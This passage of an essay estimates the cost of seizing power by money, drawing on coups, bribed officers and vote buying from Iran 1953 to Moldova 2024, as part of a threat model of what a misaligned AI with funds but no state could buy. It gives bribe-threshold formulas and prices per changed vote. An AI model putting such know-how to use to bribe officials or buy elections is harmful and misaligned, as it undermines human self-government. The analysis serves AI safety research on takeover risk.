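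How much this weakened him is less clear. *The Collapse Narrative* points out that farming, which made up most of the economy, did well during the embargo, and that Iran might have managed without oil if its politics had been stable. But the embargo persuaded American officials that Iran was heading for collapse, which was a large part of why they agreed to the coup.

The Shah's decrees probably mattered more than any of the payments. Four days before the first attempt, American military attachés in Tehran estimated that more than 99 per cent of Iranian officers would obey an order from the Shah. The decrees let officers see themselves as enforcing the law rather than breaking it. The Shah signed them only once he believed that the American and British governments were behind him, and a private buyer can't give that kind of assurance.

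The State Department also withheld its final approval until it was satisfied that enough economic aid would be available for the new government to survive. The United States then supported the Shah for another quarter of a century. The price of a friendly government in Iran, rather than just a change of prime minister, would include some of that aid.

### Guatemala and Chile

In September 1953, Roosevelt warned the Eisenhower administration against expecting the same result elsewhere. He said the operation had succeeded because the Iranian army and people supported it. The CIA was already planning to remove Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, whose government was much more stable than Mossadeq's, and Roosevelt doubted that the plan would work.

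The operation worked, on a budget of a few million dollars. In June 1954 an exiled colonel, Carlos Castillo Armas, crossed the border with a few hundred men, while CIA aircraft attacked targets in Guatemala and a CIA radio station exaggerated the size of his force. The Guatemalan army could easily have beaten him, but many of its officers feared that the United States would invade if it did, and they forced Árbenz to resign. Much of the operation's effect therefore came from the threat of the American armed forces, which did not have to fight and were not in its budget.

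Koch thinks these two quick successes misled the CIA into believing it could change governments almost anywhere at little expense. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, came to expect that luck would rescue an operation that was going badly, as it had in Tehran. In 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Even with access to all the secret files, CIA officials were subject to the selection bias described earlier.

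American operations in Chile include an unusually well-documented case in which having money was not enough. Most of the record comes from the Church Committee, a 1975 US Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies. In 1964 the CIA secretly paid more than half the campaign costs of Eduardo Frei, who won the presidency. In the next election, in September 1970, the socialist Salvador Allende came first without winning a majority, which left the final choice to the Chilean congress. The White House committee that supervised covert action approved a fund that could be used to bribe congressmen. The CIA never spent it, because American officials quickly concluded that the scheme was unworkable, even though they had the money and knew how many votes they needed.

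President Richard Nixon also ordered the CIA to encourage a military coup before Allende could take office. The main obstacle was the army's commander, René Schneider, who insisted that soldiers stay out of politics. The CIA was in touch with two groups of officers who wanted to kidnap him, and it gave weapons to one of them. On 22 October the other group shot Schneider during a kidnapping attempt, and he died three days later. The shooting united the armed forces behind the constitution, and congress confirmed Allende on 24 October. The CIA later gave money to a member of the group that had killed Schneider, partly to keep its earlier contact with the group secret.

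Over the next three years the CIA spent millions of dollars on opposition parties and on Chile's largest newspaper, while the United States cut back loans and aid. The armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973. The Church Committee found no evidence that the United States was directly involved in the coup, though US officials had kept in contact with the plotters. By the time of the coup, Chile also had very high inflation and paralysing strikes. The CIA's spending is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a coup costs, because it may not have caused this one.

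### How often covert regime change succeeded

*Covert Regime Change* (2018), by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, has the most complete list of covert American attempts. It includes more than 60 from the Cold War, and well under half of them brought a US-backed government to power. Interfering in elections and supporting coups succeeded more often than not, while backing armed rebels usually failed.

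The higher success rate for coups gives some support to the view that influence is cheap, but the United States tended to back coups where officers were already plotting and to fall back on rebels where the army was loyal. A buyer who needed to take over one particular country could not pick the easiest case, and so should expect worse odds than the CIA had and a higher cost per success.

O'Rourke finds that countries were less democratic after a successful operation and more likely to suffer civil war and mass killing. The new rulers also did not reliably do what Washington wanted, since they had to answer to people at home. In Iran, American officials warned within days of the coup that Zahedi could not safely reverse many of Mossadeq's nationalist policies. A buyer who wants institutional capture may therefore have to keep spending after a successful coup.

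### Buyers without a state

Private plots are a closer comparison for an AI that has money but no government behind it. In March 2004 Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer, tried to overthrow President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, a small, oil-rich dictatorship, and replace him with an exiled opposition leader. By most accounts Mann and his backers raised a few million dollars, about as much as the CIA had budgeted for Guatemala, not adjusting for inflation.

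Mann had hired about 70 men, many of them veterans of South Africa's wars. Police in Zimbabwe arrested them when their aircraft stopped in Harare to collect weapons, and Obiang's government arrested an advance party in its capital. South African intelligence already knew about the plot. The money had been enough for an aircraft, weapons and soldiers, but the plotters had to obtain them in countries whose governments could stop them. By contrast, the CIA's officers in Tehran worked from an embassy, where they could hide their allies after their first attempt failed and try again.

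The attempt in Venezuela in May 2020 was even weaker. Jordan Goudreau, a former American soldier who ran a small security company, had signed a contract with representatives of the Venezuelan opposition to remove President Nicolás Maduro. The contract was worth more than $200 million on paper, but almost all of that depended on a new government taking office. The representatives said they soon ended the arrangement and had paid only a small sum for expenses. Goudreau's group went ahead anyway, and about 60 men set out from Colombia by boat. Venezuelan forces killed several of them and captured most of the others, including two former American soldiers.

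Maduro's government knew about the plot in advance. One of his closest allies had talked about the group's training camps on television weeks earlier, and the Associated Press described the plot two days before the first boat arrived. No important military unit changed sides. The contract's huge face value is almost useless as an estimate of what a coup costs, because it could be paid only if the coup succeeded. The plotters had far too little money to overcome an army the size of Venezuela's.

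Private coups can succeed, despite these two failures. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed in the Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa, with about 50 men and money from exiled politicians. He overthrew the president in one night. But the Comoros had only a few hundred thousand people and hardly any army, and many observers believe that French officials knew of the plan and let it go ahead.

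The claim that coups are cheap is therefore strongest when the target is a tiny state, or when the sponsor is a government that already has agents, allies and military power in reserve. In Iran, the CIA could add perhaps $1 million to these resources and to a crisis that was already under way. Mann had more cash than that in nominal terms, though less after adjusting for inflation, and his main force never reached the target country.

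## Paying military officers to defect or stand aside

In Tehran in 1953, truckloads of soldiers joined the coup only after royalist crowds had filled the streets. The political scientist Naunihal Singh thinks most coups depend on soldiers joining the side that seems to be winning. His book *Seizing Power* compares coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and draws on hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which people do best by doing what everyone else does and so have to guess what that will be. He rejects the idea that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

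Officers don't want to fire on other units of their own army or end up on the losing side. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, told Daniel Filan in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that this is how a tenth of an army can defeat the rest. The plotters occupy a few important buildings and announce on the radio that the generals support them. The other nine-tenths may all prefer the old government, but they can't safely ask one another, so nobody contradicts the broadcast. A general who claims to speak for the army is easier to believe than a sergeant. Coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by junior ones, according to a review of Singh's book in *Australian Outlook*.

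### What a bribe can add

Take an officer who would lose $5 million by joining a coup that failed, the figure used earlier for career, liberty and perhaps life. Suppose that if the coup succeeds, the officer will be $1 million better off for having joined than for having stayed out. If the officer gives the coup a chance *p* of succeeding, the smallest bribe that makes joining worthwhile, in millions of dollars, is

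*b* = 5(1 − *p*) − *p* = 5 − 6*p*.

| Officer's estimate of the coup's chances | Smallest sufficient bribe |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $4.4 million |
| 50 per cent | $2 million |
| 80 per cent | $200,000 |
| 90 per cent | none |

A $50,000 offer changes an officer's decision only if they put the chance of victory very slightly below five in six. An officer who expects defeat won't be swayed by it, and one who is fairly sure of victory doesn't need it. Raising an officer's confidence by one percentage point has the same effect as paying them $60,000, and a convincing broadcast can raise every officer's confidence by that much at once.

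Paying an officer to stand aside costs less than paying him to join. Suppose an officer who stays in barracks would lose only $500,000 if the government survived, and would be $500,000 better off than if he had resisted a coup that won. He would need a bribe of $400,000 if the coup had a 10 per cent chance of success, and none if it had a 50 per cent chance. Some officers would refuse any of these sums, as Schneider probably would have in Chile.

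About half of all coup attempts succeed, but Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that a buyer should not infer even odds from this figure. Plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept much more than how strong governments are. A buyer who paid officers to move on a date the buyer chose would lose the benefit of that waiting.

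### South Vietnam, 1963

South Vietnam's generals called off a coup against President Ngo Dinh Diem in August 1963 and carried one out in November, with American encouragement both times. Diem was an American ally whose troops had raided Buddhist pagodas. In August the generals asked the United States to prove its support by cutting aid to Diem. Washington refused and the generals abandoned the plot, according to the National Security Archive's *A House Divided* (2025). One of the plotters said they also lacked enough troops. The CIA's station chief thought they could not have succeeded whatever the Americans promised, while the ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, blamed the station chief for promising too little.

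By October the United States had suspended part of its aid. The CIA told the generals it would not obstruct a change of government or deny aid to a new regime that seemed likely to fight the war better. Their leader, Duong Van Minh, said they needed no further support.

Money played no part in the coup until it began, at 1.15 in the afternoon of 1 November, when General Tran Van Don sent an aide to the house of Lucien Conein, the CIA's contact with the plotters, and asked him to bring as much cash as he could. The CIA's *Diem Report* (1967), an internal inquiry, gives the amounts. Conein had five million piastres in a safe, worth about $68,000 at the official rate, and took three million of them, or about $41,000 (other accounts give $42,000). Don used this to reward units that came over from the government's side. Conein later gave him another 1.75 million piastres for the families of the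 dead, for a total of about $65,000. Conein had overlooked the remaining 250,000 piastres, which were still in the safe.

The inquiry describes the $41,000 in one place as a reward for units that had joined and in another as a way to buy them off. Either way, the generals had committed themselves before they received it. American aid to South Vietnam ran to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and an assurance that it would continue was worth far more to them than the cash in Conein's safe. The payment nearly disappeared from the record. Lodge replied "Definitely not" when Minh asked in April 1964 whether Conein had given Don any money.

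Officers murdered Diem and his brother the next day. The Americans had helped to change the government, but they did not gain lasting control over the next one. CIA director John McCone had warned Kennedy that a successful coup would lead to another, and in January 1964 a different general overthrew Minh. Both Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon later blamed the 1963 coup for the instability that kept American troops in the country, although University of Virginia Press' *Silence* points out that Saigon was becoming unstable before the coup.

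### Afghanistan, 2001

On 26 September 2001 a CIA officer flew into northern Afghanistan with $3 million in a metal suitcase. The United States wanted to destroy al-Qaeda and bring down the Taliban government that sheltered it, and needed the Northern Alliance, a group of militias that still held part of the north. Woodward's *CIA Led Way With Cash Handouts* reports that by the next afternoon the officer had given $500,000 to the Alliance's intelligence chief and $1 million to its military commander.

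These men were already fighting the Taliban. The CIA also paid Taliban commanders to change sides, at about $10,000 for one with dozens of fighters and $50,000 for one with hundreds. If "dozens" means 50 and "hundreds" means 250, both prices come to $200 a fighter. One commander asked for time to think about an offer of $50,000. American soldiers then guided a bomb to a spot just outside his headquarters. The next day the CIA offered him $40,000, and he took it. The bomb had changed his estimate of which side would win and of his own chances of survival.

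The CIA put its total cash spending in Afghanistan at $70 million, including some field hospitals, and President George W. Bush called it a bargain. That figure did not include the bombing or the 316 special forces soldiers who helped direct it. CIA officers calculated that they had bought off thousands of Taliban, but they had an interest in thinking so, and many of those fighters might have gone home without being paid once the bombing broke their lines. The Los Angeles Times' *Operation Enduring Payouts* describes Americans handing out stacks of dollars to commanders in the Pakistani city of Peshawar on 13 November. By then Kabul had fallen and Taliban garrisons across eastern Afghanistan were collapsing.

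The loyalty didn't last long. The CIA typically paid a warlord $100,000, but in December 2001, at Tora Bora in the eastern mountains, hundreds of al-Qaeda fighters apparently bought safe passage from commanders the CIA was supporting. Some recipients also grew strong enough to ignore the CIA. Human Rights Watch (2013) describes how CIA cash and weapons helped Ismail Khan take control of western Afghanistan, where he kept the customs revenue from the Iranian border and called himself an emir.

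From 2003 the CIA also gave cash to the office of President Hamid Karzai, who used it to keep warlords on his side, as the reporter Matthew Rosenberg told PBS. The *New York Times* found little evidence that the cash bought the influence the agency wanted. A commentary in the *Los Angeles Times* (2013) suggested that the payments may have encouraged Karzai's public attacks on American policy, because he received the money whatever he said.

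### Iraq, 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, American special forces and intelligence agents paid senior Iraqi officers not to fight. Tommy Franks, the general in command, said he had letters from Iraqi generals saying they now worked for him. In *US army chief says Iraqi troops took bribes to surrender* (Buncombe, 2003), a Pentagon official compared the bribes with cruise missiles, which cost $1 million to $2.5 million each, and thought the payments might have mattered more than the shooting. Neither Franks nor the official named the officers or said how much they were paid.

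Most of the army did dissolve, but it might well have done so without the bribes. In a RAND study, *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak*, Hosmer (2007) found that Iraqi soldiers of every rank thought defeat was certain. After days of bombing and leaflets, the best division of the Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's elite force, had shrunk from about 13,000 men to fewer than 1,000 without ever meeting American ground troops. Another division set out from northern Iraq with 7,800 men and reached Baghdad with 50.

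Researchers who interviewed about 30 Iraqi prisoners that April were told that small groups of soldiers had surrendered on their own, without orders, while their officers looked away or had already left. This is only weak evidence against the bribery story, because most of the prisoners were ordinary soldiers and a bribed general might have sent no orders. But desertion was too widespread for bribes to some of the generals to explain most of it. If the Pentagon paid a general whose men were about to leave anyway, the bribe would have seemed to work completely.

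### Afghanistan, 2021

Twenty years after the CIA's suitcase of cash, the Taliban were making the offers. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion on Afghanistan's army and police, according to SIGAR (2026), the American government's inspector for the reconstruction. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw. American air strikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the agreement.

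The Taliban made the first deals in villages, where they offered soldiers and police money for their weapons. Some policemen had gone six to nine months without pay. In a *Washington Post* story carried by the Press Herald, a police commander near Kandahar said the Taliban had been offering $150 to anyone who surrendered and joined them. He asked the reporter whether the price had changed, and his men leaned forward to hear the answer.

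After President Joe Biden announced in April 2021 that the withdrawal would go ahead without conditions, surrenders spread from districts to provincial capitals. In Herat province, negotiators took one night to arrange the surrender of the governor, senior security officials and hundreds of troops. An official in Kabul heard that one of his superiors had surrendered in Herat and asked, "If he does that, what should I do?" Trofimov reports that the governor of Ghazni accepted safe passage and gave his Taliban successor flowers.

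SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* concludes that the Taliban took most districts through negotiated surrender. It quotes the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group, as saying that many Afghan fighters fight only while they are paid and think they can win. By 2021 these fighters were no longer being paid and no longer thought they could win.

Nobody knows how much the Taliban spent in total. The Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on its books, and paying each of them $150 would have cost $45 million, or one two-thousandth of what the Americans had spent. The price would have been higher in 2019, when American aircraft still protected those men and Afghan forces were retaking territory. It fell largely because the Americans announced that they were leaving.

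### What governments pay for loyalty

A government that fears its army can make officers more expensive to bribe by giving them income it can take away. Suppose a colonel earns $500,000 a year from import licences that the president can cancel, and expects to keep them for ten years. By defecting, the colonel would risk losing $5 million as well as going to prison. The president can spread that sum over ten years and stop paying at any time, while a rival would have to offer most of it upfront or rely on the colonel believing a promise to pay later.

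The economist Gabriel Leon tested whether such spending works in *Loyalty for Sale?* (2014). Coups were more likely in countries that spent a relatively small share of national income on their armed forces, and military spending rose more after successful coups than after failed ones. Leon interprets these findings to mean that soldiers sometimes take power to get more money, and that rulers pay them not to. The first finding is hard to interpret on its own because a ruler who expects a coup may raise the military budget, which would make high spending look more dangerous than it is.

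Rulers can also fund rival forces to watch the army. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups are more likely to fail where such forces exist, but that creating a new one can provoke the army into an attempt. One of Saddam's several such forces, the Fedayeen Saddam militia, received 40 per cent more pay than regular soldiers, often with help towards cars and housing. They fought the Americans harder than almost any other force in 2003. The extra pay can't have been the only reason, because other Iraqis hated them and they could expect revenge if Saddam fell. Saddam's precautions against a coup also weakened the army, because he put incompetent relatives in command and kept regular units out of Baghdad.

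### Venezuela, 2019 to 2026

Nicolás Maduro used most of these methods. He put officers in charge of food distribution and the state oil company, let the armed forces run their own mining and oil business, and kept Cuban guards around him. In January 2019 the head of the national assembly, Juan Guaidó, declared himself acting president, with American support, and offered an amnesty to soldiers who changed sides. An amnesty is worth something only if the new government takes power, so in the earlier example it adds to the $1 million an officer gains by joining a winning coup but does not reduce the $5 million he loses if the coup fails.

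At dawn on 30 April 2019, Guaidó appeared near an air base in Caracas and announced that the army was with him, but anyone watching could see only a few dozen soldiers. John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, said the defence minister and two other senior officials had promised to help remove Maduro. All three stayed with Maduro, and the uprising was over by evening. The chief of the intelligence police changed sides but had to flee the country. If the three officials had made promises, Singh's theory explains why they broke them, since each would have been waiting to see whether the army moved.

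The United States then offered a reward for information leading to Maduro's arrest, starting at $15 million in 2020 and rising to $25 million in January 2025 and $50 million that August. An American federal agent also met secretly with Maduro's chief pilot, Bitner Villegas, and suggested that he divert the president's plane to a place where the Americans could seize Maduro. Associated Press' *US agent tried to recruit Maduro's pilot to capture Venezuelan leader* (2025) reports that the agent promised him immense wealth. The effort lasted 16 months and failed, according to *US attempted to capture Venezuela's Maduro by bribing his pilot, report claims* (Fisayo-Bambi, 2025). The pilot was an air force general whose position depended on Maduro, and he would have had to carry out the betrayal alone.

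The Americans had offered the pilot a large sum to deliver Maduro, but in the end they sent their own soldiers, who attacked Caracas on 3 January 2026, captured him and flew him to New York. Cuba said that 32 of its soldiers and intelligence officers died in the raid. American newspapers reported that a CIA source close to Maduro helped to locate him. If the CIA paid this person, the sum is not public. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the government. The Associated Press (2026) reported that two weeks later, more than a dozen of the officials whom American prosecutors had charged with drug trafficking alongside Maduro were still in office. The Americans may have paid for information, but there is no sign that they paid the army to defect or stand aside.

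### When payment worked

The two Afghan cases are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. In both 2001 and 2021, Afghan commanders, some of them the same men, changed sides within weeks for modest sums. The Taliban lost in 2001 and won in 2021. Their opponents had far more money both times, but had full American air support only in 2001. David Barno, a retired American general, told SIGAR that in both years Afghans "looked at the likelihood of success and flipped".

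Payment worked best when recipients already thought the buyer's side would win, and when their own government had stopped paying or protecting them. It also helped that most of them only had to stop fighting. Until the last day, by contrast, Maduro's officers had a good income and a government that looked likely to survive, and they were asked to act first. In South Vietnam the generals were willing but uncertain, and American assurances largely did what a bribe might have done.

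Buyers with armed force paid the low prices in these records because they, or events, had already changed what officers expected. A misaligned AI with money but no visible force would start at the price in the table's top row, $4.4 million for one officer. It could get a lower price only by first convincing officers that it would win, and cash alone did not convince them in any of these cases.

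## Buying votes one at a time

When Afghan commanders changed sides for money in 2001, the people who had paid them could see it. Voters who take money usually vote in secret, so the buyer can't tell which of them kept the bargain.

Without a secret ballot, votes would be very easy to buy. Murugesan and Tyran (2023), in *The Puzzling Practice of Paying “Cash for Votes”*, point out that one vote almost never decides an election, so like Rasmusen and Ramseyer's legislators, voters could then sell their votes cheaply even if the result left them all worse off. With a secret ballot, voters can take the money and still vote against the policy the buyer wants, so a buyer who foresees this has no reason to pay.

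People still buy votes, however. The practice is illegal in over 90 per cent of countries, according to International IDEA's *Vote Buying*, but a third of people in one Philippine survey said someone had offered them cash for their vote. Murugesan and Tyran also cite a study of Turkey's 2011 election, which used a questioning method that hides each person's answer. It found that parties had approached more than a third of the electorate, twice as many as admitted it when asked directly.

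### How buyers cope with the secret ballot

Many parties rely on brokers, local people who hand out the money and vouch for those who take it. The most detailed record comes from Taiwan, where Chin-Shou Wang spent two months inside a campaign of the ruling party, the Kuomintang, during the 1993 county elections. *Dilemmas of Electoral Clientelism* (Wang and Kurzman, 2007) describes one township of 21,161 voters where the party bought 14,090 votes. It used 647 agents, each of whom paid about 20 relatives, friends or neighbours. Because each agent paid so few people, none held much money, and a voter who went to the police would be betraying someone they knew.

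Good agents were scarce. One prominent broker said that all eight candidates in an election had asked for his help. Some agents kept part of the money, and others were found to support the opposition. In another township the party gave two rival factions enough money to buy 20,000 votes, although the township had only about 18,000 voters. The party also paid one faction only to stop it from joining the other side, and expected it to pass none of the money on to voters. A misaligned AI could probably keep better lists than a party office, but for each township of this size it would still need hundreds of people whose neighbours trusted them.

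Anyone can see who goes to a polling station, so parties also pay their own supporters to turn out and their opponents' supporters to stay at home. Paying supporters to turn out is of little use to a newcomer, because it works only for a side that already has supporters who might not vote.

Gifts can win votes even if nobody checks how people voted. Murugesan and Tyran describe an experiment in Kenya in which people heard radio recordings about invented candidates. Listeners, especially poor ones, liked a candidate more when the recording mentioned handouts. They also thought that candidate more likely to win. Other voters feel obliged to return a favour, and party agents in Paraguay sought out such people. *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?* (Ascencio and Chang, 2024) argues that voters who receive an offer become less sure that their vote is secret, and so more likely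 to vote as the buyer wants.

Candidates may also pay simply because their rivals do. A study of a local election in Mumbai found that candidates thought it too risky to be the only one who gave voters nothing. Widespread vote buying is therefore weak evidence that it gets politicians elected.

### Recorded prices

| Place and date | Price per vote | Typical daily wage | Price in days' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
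| Taiwan, one county, 1993 | $10 | $45 | 0.2 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe, March 2006 | $7.10 | $3.30 | 2 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe, July 2006 | $4.20 | $3.30 | 1.3 |
| Philippines, 2010s | $1 to $30 | $8 | up to 4 |
| India, 2014 | $17 to $43 | $4 | 4 to 11 |
| Moldova, September and October 2024 | $280 per recipient | $38 | 7 |

The wages are rough estimates, and the one for São Tomé is income per head. The São Tomé prices are medians from Vicente's survey in *Is Vote Buying Effective?* (2007), and the Indian and Philippine ranges come from Murugesan and Tyran. The Moldovan figure is the total that police reported divided by the number of people they said were in the scheme.

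Buying many votes is expensive even when each one is cheap. Wang and Kurzman estimate that paying two-thirds of the Taiwanese county's voters would have cost more than $4 million. Salaries, brokers' commissions, advertising and other costs came to at least as much again. The total would have been 12 times the legal spending limit for a single county race, and they doubt that even the Kuomintang could have afforded this in every county.

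### The price of a changed vote

Many people who sell their vote would have voted that way anyway, and others take the money and vote for someone else. The price of a changed vote is therefore the payment divided by the share of recipients whose behaviour it changed. If a party pays $20 a head and one recipient in five acts differently, each changed vote costs $100. That $100 shifts the margin between the candidates by two votes if the voter switches from the rival, but by only one if the voter is a supporter who would otherwise have stayed at home.

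In the Taiwanese township, the Kuomintang candidate received 7,691 votes, 45 per cent fewer than the party had bought. The party paid $10 for each vote it bought, or about $18 for each vote he received. Each changed vote must have cost more, because many of these people would have voted for him without being paid. If 6,000 of them would have done so, the party paid about $83 for each of the other 1,691 votes, not counting the cost of brokers. He won the county with 51.3 per cent against an incumbent whom most polls had favoured, so the money may have decided the result. But the party also put more people and political effort into this race than into any earlier one for the post.

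Party records can't show what voters would have done without the money. Researchers can't ethically buy votes to find out, so they have tested campaigns against vote buying instead. Vicente ran the best-known of these trials before São Tomé's presidential election of July 2006. He chose 50 areas and randomly picked 40 to receive a leaflet from the electoral commission saying that vote buying was illegal. Canvassers told people that whether they accepted a gift mattered less than whether it decided their vote. Vicente's team interviewed 1,034 people both before and after the election.

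According to Green's summary, also titled *Is Vote Buying Effective?*, turnout fell by 3 to 6 percentage points where the leaflets went out. The incumbent's vote rose by nearly 4 points and the challenger's fell by about as much. Vicente infers that vote buying had been bringing people to the polls and helping the challenger, who had entered the race late. The leaflets, which an official body had signed, might also have helped the incumbent by reminding people of the authorities. An effect of this size would not have changed the result, because the incumbent won by almost 22 points.

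If the challenger paid half the voters $4.20 each and gained 4 points as a result, then one recipient in 12 or 13 changed their vote, and each changed vote cost about $53, or half a month's income. The leaflets weakened vote buying but didn't end it, so its full effect may have been larger and the cost per vote lower. Vicente quotes an anonymous resident who was untroubled by the practice: "Anyway, I can vote for whoever I want."

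*Eat Widely, Vote Wisely* (Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial in Uganda's 2016 elections, in an area with about 1.2 million registered voters. Campaigners dropped leaflets, held three meetings in each chosen village and asked villagers to pass a resolution against vote buying. Only a third of the resolutions were promises to stop selling votes. The rest were advice to "eat widely, but vote wisely", meaning people should take the gifts and then vote as they liked.

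In parishes where the campaign against vote buying covered every polling station, the incumbent president lost 3.2 points and incumbent members of parliament lost 4.2. Incumbents do most of the vote buying in Uganda, so this could mean that their bribes had been working. But challengers responded to the campaign by canvassing harder and buying more votes themselves, and Blattman and colleagues conclude that voters' weaker sense of obligation can't explain the whole swing. By the 2021 election the effect on the president's vote had disappeared. The campaign in São Tomé hurt the challenger rather than the incumbent, so vote buying doesn't consistently protect whoever is in power.

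Survey evidence is less favourable to buyers. Guardado and Wantchekon, in *Do gifts buy votes?* (2021), studied 17 African elections and found that gifts went with higher turnout in six of them. This visibly helped a particular party in only one, Nigeria's in 2003.

*The Machine Works* (2025) pools 49 estimates from 13 studies and finds no clear effect of vote buying on turnout. It attributes such weak results to the studies combining payments to vote, to stay at home and to switch votes, because the effects of the first two cancel out. In a survey after Mexico's 2021 elections, people who said a party had rewarded them for turning out were 18 percentage points more likely to vote than similar people who had received no offer.

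At $20 a person, an extra vote would cost about $110. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on about 40 people, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 36 percentage points. Part of the effect may also come from contact with a party worker, since a doorstep visit without payment raises turnout by about 6 points. If the payment accounts for only the other 12 points, an extra vote costs about $170.

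### Moldova, 2024 and 2025

On 20 October 2024 Moldovans voted in a presidential election and in a referendum on writing the goal of joining the European Union into their constitution. Ilan Shor, a businessman and former politician, wanted them to reject the amendment. A Moldovan court had convicted him of fraud in his absence, and he was living in Russia. The constitutional court had declared his party unconstitutional in 2023.

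Police said that people linked to Shor sent more than $15 million to over 130,000 Moldovans in September 2024, and the Kyiv Independent reports that they sent another $24 million in October. RFE/RL reports that this $39 million went out in about a million transfers through Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank. The police chief put the number of people with accounts at 138,000. DW reports that they could collect money through the bank's app in return for their own and their relatives' votes. Paying voters directly avoided the Kuomintang's problem of brokers who kept the cash, but it left records that police could count. Recipients also had instructions to spread false claims about the EU on Telegram, so part of the money paid for propaganda.

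Shor replied that "all payments are legal", according to The Globe Post. When the police announced their total, they had released no direct evidence that the transfers bought votes, and they answered to a government that Shor was trying to defeat. In April 2025 the prime minister, Dorin Recean, said that Russia had spent nearly €200 million ($220 million) buying votes in the two contests, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia spends nearly $220 million to rig Moldova's election, EU referendum*. That is more than 1 per cent of Moldova's national output. If Recean was right, the bank transfers made up less than a fifth of that spending.

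The referendum passed with 50.35 per cent, a margin of 10,564 votes out of almost 1.5 million. The number of people in the scheme, not counting their relatives, was equal to about 9 per cent of the votes cast. If one in five of them cast a "no" vote they would not otherwise have cast, the network gained 27,600 votes at about $1,400 each, and another $15 million at the same rate would have reversed the result. On Recean's figure, each vote cost about $8,000, and reversing the result would have taken another $84 million. Nobody knows the true share, and the next 10,000 votes might have been harder to buy.

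These sums are small for a state and within reach of a very rich individual. But Shor also had the remains of a national party, the services of a Russian state bank, and refuge in a country that would not extradite him. The scheme was too large to stay secret, and police described it publicly more than two weeks before the vote. Someone without a safe base abroad would have run a much greater risk.

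The same voters re-elected Maia Sandu, the pro-European president whom Shor opposed. She led the first round with 42 per cent and won the second on 3 November with 55 per cent. Before the parliamentary election of September 2025, Sandu accused Moscow of spending hundreds of millions of euros to buy votes again. Her party won just over half the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. The authorities excluded two pro-Russian parties in the last days of the campaign, at least one of them over suspected illegal funding, so the result doesn't show how well the money would have worked if the authorities had not intervened.

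Punishment has been slow, and most of the long sentences are for financing Shor's party before 2024. Evghenia Guțul, the governor of the autonomous region of Gagauzia, was sentenced to seven years in prison in August 2025. In June 2026 an appeal court upheld the seven-and-a-half-year sentence of Shor's close ally Marina Tauber, according to European Pravda's *У Молдові залишили незмінним вирок для соратниці Шора, засудженої до 7,5 років* (2026). On 1 December 2026 a court gave the party's former head in the district of Telenești four years, two of them suspended, for helping it accept illegal money in 2022. It also ordered the confiscation of 2.5 million lei (about $145,000), Tribuna's *Președinta organizației teritoriale Telenești a fostului Partid Politic „Șor”, recunoscută vinovată* (2026) reports.

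People lower down have mostly faced lighter penalties. By late October 2024 police had fined about 500 people for taking money. Three people whom journalists had exposed for bribing voters received suspended sentences in July 2026, and prosecutors said they would appeal (Sereteanu 2026, *«Тетя Рая» и еще двое фигурантов дела об электоральной коррупции*). Calmis found in *Șor și cei 40 de complici* that at least 17 of the 40 Shor accomplices who had stood trial left the country before being convicted.

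## Campaign spending and foreign influence campaigns

Shor's network paid voters directly, which is a crime in Moldova. Most political money is spent lawfully, on things such as advertisements, staff and getting supporters to the polls. A misaligned AI could pay for much of this openly through any person or company willing to sign for the spending.

In elections to the US House of Representatives, the candidate who spends more wins about nine times in ten. Much of this correlation has causes other than the spending itself. Donors give to people they expect to deal with after the election, so safe incumbents raise money easily and hopeless challengers raise hardly any. Good candidates also attract both votes and donations. The political scientist Gary Jacobson showed in the 1970s that incumbents who spend the most tend to do worse. This is because incumbents spend heavily only when they are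 in trouble.

The economist Steven Levitt tried to get round this in 1994 by looking at House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. The candidates' personal qualities stay largely the same between contests, so comparing their results helps isolate the effect of spending. Levitt found that an extra $100,000 (about $240,000 in 2024 prices) added at most a third of a percentage point to a candidate's vote. At that rate, gaining three points would cost more than $2 million in 2024 prices, if the opponent didn't respond. Rematches are unusual, though, and donors may still give more to a candidate whose chances have improved since last time.

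### What experiments have found

In a typical randomised experiment on campaigning, a campaign visits, phones or writes to a random part of a list of voters, and researchers later ask people across the whole list whom they support. Because chance decides who is contacted, the candidate's popularity can't distort the comparison. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 40 such experiments and added nine new ones. In general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets.

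Campaigns did change some minds when they contacted voters several months before an election, but the effect had worn off by Election Day, according to a Mother Jones summary of the findings. Campaigns could also persuade people if they made an unusual effort to identify voters who were open to persuasion. Working America, a canvassing group with union ties, ran early experiments to learn which voters responded and then concentrated on them. In one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman (2017). If a conversation cost $20 and the usual methods persuaded nobody, each of those votes cost about $360.

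These experiments measure the effect of one more visit or letter on people who have already been hearing from both sides for months. They can't show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning. Few of them tested television or online advertising, where much of the money goes.

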